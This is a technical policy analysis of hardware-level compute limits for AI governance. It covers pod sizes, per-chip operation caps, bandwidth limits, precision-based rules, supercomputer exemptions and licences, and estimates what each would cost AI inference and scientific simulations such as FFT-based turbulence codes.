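A pod must be large enough to hold the biggest model its owner serves, plus the KV cache. *Musings on reported cost of compute* (2025) argues that the size of model a company can practically use grows with the memory of its racks or pods. Models have grown quickly as racks replaced eight-chip servers. Qwen3.8, which anyone can download, has 2.4 trillion parameters. Nvidia notes, however, that the cost of serving it depends mainly on the small share of parameters active for each token. If a regulator allows larger pods so that companies can serve such models, each pod can also do more training.

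Google has gone furthest in this direction. *Our eighth generation TPUs* describes an inference pod of 1,152 chips, each with 288 gigabytes of memory, connected by a network that Google designed for large reasoning models. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* reports that up to 1,024 of the chips are active and that each has a peak speed of 10.1 PFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic.

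The table assumes that weights take one byte per parameter and fill half the pod's memory during inference, and that training takes 16 bytes per parameter. The ceilings assume 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. For Google's chip, they also assume that 16-bit arithmetic runs at a quarter of the 4-bit speed.

| Pod | Chip memory | Largest model it could serve (parameters) | Largest model it could train (parameters) | Training ceiling in 90 days (FLOP) |
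|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 1.28 TB | 0.6 trillion | 80 billion | 4.9 × 10^22 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack | 13.5 TB | 7 trillion | 840 billion | 5 × 10^23 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin rack | 20.7 TB | 10 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 9 × 10^23 |
| Google TPU 8i pod | 295 TB | 150 trillion | 18 trillion | 8 × 10^24 |

Whether this conflict matters depends on the threshold. A regulator enforcing California's threshold of 10^26 operations could allow racks for inference, because the threshold is 200 times a GB200 rack's 90-day ceiling. But the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues' treaty would leave unmonitored could not serve Qwen3.8 in practice, because even with 4-bit weights the model would leave only 80 gigabytes for all users' KV caches combined. A rack that could serve it would exceed the treaty's monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations after about two days of training. Google's inference pod comes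 close to the EU's threshold in 90 days.

A speed cap would ease the conflict, since a pod can have plenty of memory without fast arithmetic. For example, according to the engineers' model, the 96 H20s in Moonshot's comparison could serve a trillion-parameter model at about two requests per second. Their combined peak speed is only about 14 PFLOP/s, slightly less than that of 16 H100s, so their 90-day training ceiling would be about 4 × 10^22 operations.

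Slower chips would make users wait longer. In the model, the first word of an answer appeared after an average of 4.4 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds when H200s handled the long prompts. Nine of the twelve groups of H20s had to do prefill, so an operator with many long prompts would need many more chips.

### What a cap on operations would cost

A cap on each chip's total operations would affect inference providers very differently, depending on what they serve. DeepSeek's model uses about 7.4 × 10^10 operations to read or write one token. On the day DeepSeek reported, the KV cache supplied 56% of the input, which left 434 billion tokens to process. The whole service therefore performed 3.2 × 10^22 operations that day. At that rate, it would match the operations used in the model's pretraining in about 100 days.

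Spread over 1,800 chips, the total is about 5 × 10^20 operations per chip per month. The monthly allowance of 10^21 operations would stop an H100 in training after 23 days, but it would not have affected DeepSeek's service. Much of the difference arises because decode performs fewer operations per second than training.

The GB200 rack in Lucid's calculation is much busier. If it spent all its time on prefill at half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity, each chip would perform 6.5 × 10^21 operations a month. A monthly cap of 4.6 × 10^19 operations per chip would keep a rack below the treaty's monitoring threshold. Under that cap, a provider with racks that busy would need about 140 times as many chips to do the same work, and DeepSeek would have needed about 12 times as many.

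Operators could reduce the effect of a looser cap by having chips take turns at prefill, since decode uses up the allowance slowly. That would not help a provider whose work is mostly prefill, because its chips would use up any allowance faster than chips training a model in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. Combining the cap with random routing would push agent services towards mostly prefill work, because their chips would have to process the whole conversation again at almost every call.

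## What would the limits cost scientific computing?

A company can usually fit a whole inference service in one pod if the pod is large enough. But the biggest scientific simulations don't fit in any pod that regulators have proposed, and their parts have to exchange data at every step.

A simulation of air, water or metal divides space into a grid of cells and calculates new values for every cell at each short time step. A large grid fills the memory of thousands of chips, so each chip holds one block of it and needs data from the others. How much data it needs depends on the method.

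### Exchange between neighbours

Many weather and fluid-flow programs update each cell of a grid from the cells around it. A chip that holds one block of the grid needs only the outermost cells of the neighbouring blocks, so its communication grows with the block's surface area while its computation grows with the block's volume.

Suppose a grid has 10,000 cells in each direction, with one 16-byte value per cell, and 1,000 pods share it. Each pod holds a cube with 1,000 cells on a side, or 16 GB of data. It sends one layer of cells from each of its six faces, which comes to 96 MB. Under Lucid Computing's limit of 125 MB/s, that takes 0.8 seconds.

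Even this is slow, because a GB200 rack could do the arithmetic for a billion cells in well under a second. Real programs also send several quantities, such as pressure and temperature, and often more than one layer, and they run for many steps. *Molecular Fluctuations Inhibit Intermittency in Compressible Turbulence* (2025) describes simulations of 1.5 to 2 million steps on 256 or 512 nodes (servers) of Frontier, a US government supercomputer. With a delay of 0.8 seconds per step, a run of 2 million steps would spend 18 days on exchanges. All the simulations and analysis in that study took about 15,000 GPU-hours, which is less than 15 hours on 256 nodes, though on different grids.

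Low-communication training methods don't solve this problem for simulations. A model can learn from late or approximate updates, but in a simulation a wrong value at the edge of a block spreads inwards with every step. A simulation can send three layers of edge values at once and then skip two exchanges, but it still sends the same amount of data.

### Exchange between all chips

Other programs rely on the Fourier transform, which rewrites a pattern in space as a sum of waves. The standard algorithm is the fast Fourier transform (FFT). *Challenges in fluid flow simulations using Exascale computing* (2019) explains that an FFT involves all the data, so the processors have to communicate globally. If each chip holds a flat slab of the grid, it can transform the lines of values within its slab. To transform the lines that run across the slabs, it needs a piece of every other slab, so every chip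 sends a different piece of its data to every other chip. This operation is called a transpose.

Transposing the 10,000-cubed grid moves almost all of its 16 TB. Each of the 1,000 pods must send about 16 GB, which takes 128 seconds at 125 MB/s.

In *GPU-enabled extreme-scale turbulence simulations* (2024), Yeung, Ravikumar and colleagues report that 512 nodes of the Frontier supercomputer, with a total of 2,048 GPUs, exchanged 17.6 TB with each other in 0.59 seconds. Under the link limit, 1,000 racks with 72,000 chips would need 141 seconds for the same exchange, about 240 times as long.

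The program simulates turbulence, the irregular swirling of a fluid, and makes 14 such exchanges per step. On a grid with 16,384 points on a side, each step took 11.5 seconds, with exchanges taking about 70% of that time. Under the limit, the exchanges in each step would take 33 minutes. These simulations often need tens of thousands of steps, and a run of 20,000 would take about 15 months instead of less than three days.

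Many scientific programs besides turbulence simulations use FFTs. *A Survey of Numerical Methods Utilizing Mixed Precision Arithmetic* (2020) counts more than a dozen such applications in the US government's exascale computing programme, and molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of atoms, also depends on FFTs. Yeung and colleagues also mention materials science and medical imaging. Fast links help materials programs in general. In *Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems for faster-than-real-time precipitate aging predictions* (2026), a program that predicts how particles grow inside metal alloys gained more from the GPUs on Frontier than from those on an older supercomputer, Summit, largely because it spent less time on communication.

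Even without any rule, performance drops when a computation spreads beyond one server. *Scalable Multi-node Fast Fourier Transform on GPUs* (2022) found that FFTs ran efficiently inside one Nvidia server because of NVLink, but slowed suddenly when spread across more servers.

Researchers have looked for ways to avoid the all-to-all exchange. *Petascale turbulence simulation using a highly parallel fast multipole method on GPUs* (2011) describes a simulation on more than 4,000 GPUs that treated distant points in groups. An FFT program on the same number of processes reached only 14% efficiency. Faster networks have since made FFTs practical on far larger machines, and Yeung and colleagues note that FFTs are more accurate, for a given number of grid points, than methods that use only neighbouring points. A scientist who switched to one of those methods would need a finer grid to get equally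 good results.

The limits would not affect a simulation that fits inside one pod. Yeung and colleagues' program needs about 42 bytes of memory per grid point, so a GB200 rack could hold a grid with about 6,800 points on a side. Their largest grid has 32,768 points on a side and would fill about 110 racks.

### The largest machines

TOP500, which has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers since 1993, uses a benchmark that solves a huge set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. A second benchmark, HPL-MxP, does much of the same kind of work in lower precision, which is closer to AI training. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives the June scores, and the top ten did not change in the November list (TOP500, 2026). An exaflop per second is 10^18 operations per second.

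| Machine | Processors | 64-bit speed (exaflops per second) | Mixed-precision speed (exaflops per second) | Operations in 90 days at the mixed-precision speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, Shenzhen | about 45,000 | 2.20 | 7.92 | 6 × 10^25 |
| El Capitan, California | about 45,000 | 1.81 | 16.7 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Frontier, Tennessee | about 38,000 | 1.35 | 11.4 | 9 × 10^25 |

El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons, so the United States can maintain them without test explosions. Frontier is open to scientists in many fields. JUPITER in Germany is Europe's only machine above one exaflop per second in 64-bit arithmetic. It has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and researchers use it to simulate the climate and train language models.

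All four machines would exceed every pod limit proposed so far. Frontier would have to be split into about 150 pods to meet the 256-accelerator limit that the US government suggested in 2023. It also has four times as many chips as Google's 8,960-chip TPU pod.

A regulator has to consider these machines because they can train large AI models, and scientists use them to do so. At its mixed-precision benchmark speed, El Capitan would reach the EU's threshold in a week and California's in about 70 days, though actual training would run at a different speed. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used its Frontier supercomputer to train ORBIT, a weather and climate model with up to 113 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the largest version's training state takes 1.8 terabytes, more than 16 H100s can hold.

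LineShine has no accelerators, so rules built only into AI accelerators would not limit it, even though it would pass the EU's threshold in about 15 days at its mixed-precision speed.

### Is there a link limit that spares simulations?

A bandwidth limit probably can't accommodate programs that use all-to-all exchange and still slow ordinary training much. Each GPU in Yeung and colleagues' 512-node turbulence run sent about 10 GB/s, averaged over a whole step. Ordinary training of a 671-billion-parameter model on 72-chip pods needs only about 1.9 GB/s per chip, because a pod sends one gradient however many chips it has. A limit loose enough for the turbulence program would let a 72-chip pod send 750 GB/s, which would slow ordinary training by a factor of only 1.2.

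Neighbour exchange leaves more room for a bandwidth limit. A pod would need about 10 GB/s to send 96 MB in a hundredth of a second. A limit at that rate would slow ordinary training of the same model by a factor of about 14, but it would slow low-communication training with INTELLECT-1's settings by a factor of only 1.07. The limit would therefore work only against developers who didn't switch to low-communication training.

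These are rough estimates for two kinds of program. Ansari found in April 2026 that the literature had no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training while permitting legitimate high-performance computing. To find out, somebody would have to run a range of real scientific programs and the best low-communication training methods under the same successively tighter limits.

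### Limiting only low-precision arithmetic

If no single link limit works, regulators could apply the limits only to chips that are fast at the arithmetic AI uses. AI developers train mostly in 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, while many simulations need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. A maker could sell a chip for science with full-speed links and very slow low-precision arithmetic. This rule would be strictly local, since the maker would set the chip's speeds before sale and nobody would have to report anything afterwards.

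A developer could still train on such chips in higher precision. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit, 67 trillion in 32-bit and 34 trillion in 64-bit, so training would be about 15 times slower in 32-bit and about 29 times slower in 64-bit. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, a fleet of 200,000 H100s, the size of xAI's Colossus, would perform about 4 × 10^25 operations in 32-bit or 2 × 10^25 in 64-bit. Both totals are below California's threshold and above the EU's.

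The rule would also restrict some scientific computing. Yeung and colleagues' turbulence program runs in 32-bit, so it would be exempt only if the limits applied solely to 16-bit and lower precision. Scientists are moving towards lower precision because it is much faster. Frontier's mixed-precision score is 8.4 times its 64-bit score, and TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* (2025) calls such calculations "crucial for AI and scientific simulation". Training models like ORBIT would not be exempt, because it is AI training.

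A single chip with two modes, one with fast links and one with fast low-precision arithmetic, would be more convenient but much easier to abuse. A developer could compute gradients in the low-precision mode, store them in the host computer's memory, then switch modes and exchange them over the fast links. The chip can't control what the host stores, so each chip would have to be permanently set to one mode.

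### Exempting listed facilities

A government could instead exempt named supercomputers. Few are very large, and only five on the TOP500 list exceed one exaflop per second in 64-bit arithmetic. The exempt machines' chips could still enforce a membership list, as in Fixed Set, but with tens of thousands of members instead of 16 or 72.

Someone has to decide which facilities count as scientific. Eagle, seventh on the list, belongs to Microsoft's cloud service and uses H100s. The Italian energy company Eni owns the sixth and eighth. Smaller university clusters might not make the list.

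US export rules offer a precedent for setting a threshold by system size. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. That volume corresponds to 6,400 square feet of floor with racks six and a half feet tall. The definition uses volume as a proxy for link speed, which it doesn't specify, since chips packed into one room can be wired together cheaply.

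According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), officials considered formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth, as well as simply counting processors. They chose to measure 64-bit speed because the alternatives all raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

About 3,000 H100s meet the current definition, on either the 64-bit or the 32-bit test. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, just under the EU's threshold, so the definition happens to set a useful limit for the H100. But if a chipmaker increased 16-bit speed without increasing 64-bit speed, companies could do more training without meeting the definition. A company could also avoid meeting it by spreading its chips over a larger floor.

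Applying the definition also requires outside information. A commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the operator of a smaller computer could quietly upgrade it past the threshold with parts from other suppliers. The bureau said it would keep adding known supercomputer sites to its list of restricted organisations, and that exporters should evaluate what they learn in the normal course of business. It shared another commenter's worry that Chinese users could rent equivalent computing from abroad. Even so, the Semiconductor Industry Association suggested that the bureau ask its technical advisers about defining a data centre by a similar test, capacity within a given volume.

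A regulator would have to check what an exempt facility runs, because its machine could train a model above the threshold. Power records would not be enough. Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Public laboratories have better records. Yeung and colleagues, for example, got their time on Frontier through a US Department of Energy award programme, so officials already knew which project was using the machine and why. Oil companies and cloud providers have no such process.

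### Licences for larger pods

The third option is to let a project apply for a bigger pod for a limited time. The adjustable cap that O'Gara and colleagues describe could be adapted for this.

Time limits suit simulations well. The 20,000-step turbulence run would take less than three days on Frontier's 2,048 GPUs, so a one-week licence would be more than enough. In a week, 2,048 H100s at 40% utilisation could do about 5 × 10^23 operations of training, half the level at which Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would ban a training run. If the licence never expired, the H100s would pass that level in two weeks and the EU's threshold in less than five months.

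The weakness is renewal, because long simulations save their state and resume later, as training runs do. If a laboratory asked for a fifth week to finish a climate simulation, the authority would need to know that the previous four had gone to the same simulation and not to a language model. It would then be adding up chip-weeks by project, which local rules were supposed to make unnecessary. If it refused all renewals, a simulation that needed two months could not run.

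Licences would also delay work. A research group that wanted to test its program on 512 nodes for an hour would need the authority's signature first. Yeung and colleagues ran dozens of such tests to find the fastest way to divide their grid. An authority could issue short licences automatically, without asking what they were for, but then a developer could collect them too, unless the authority counted how many each group had received.
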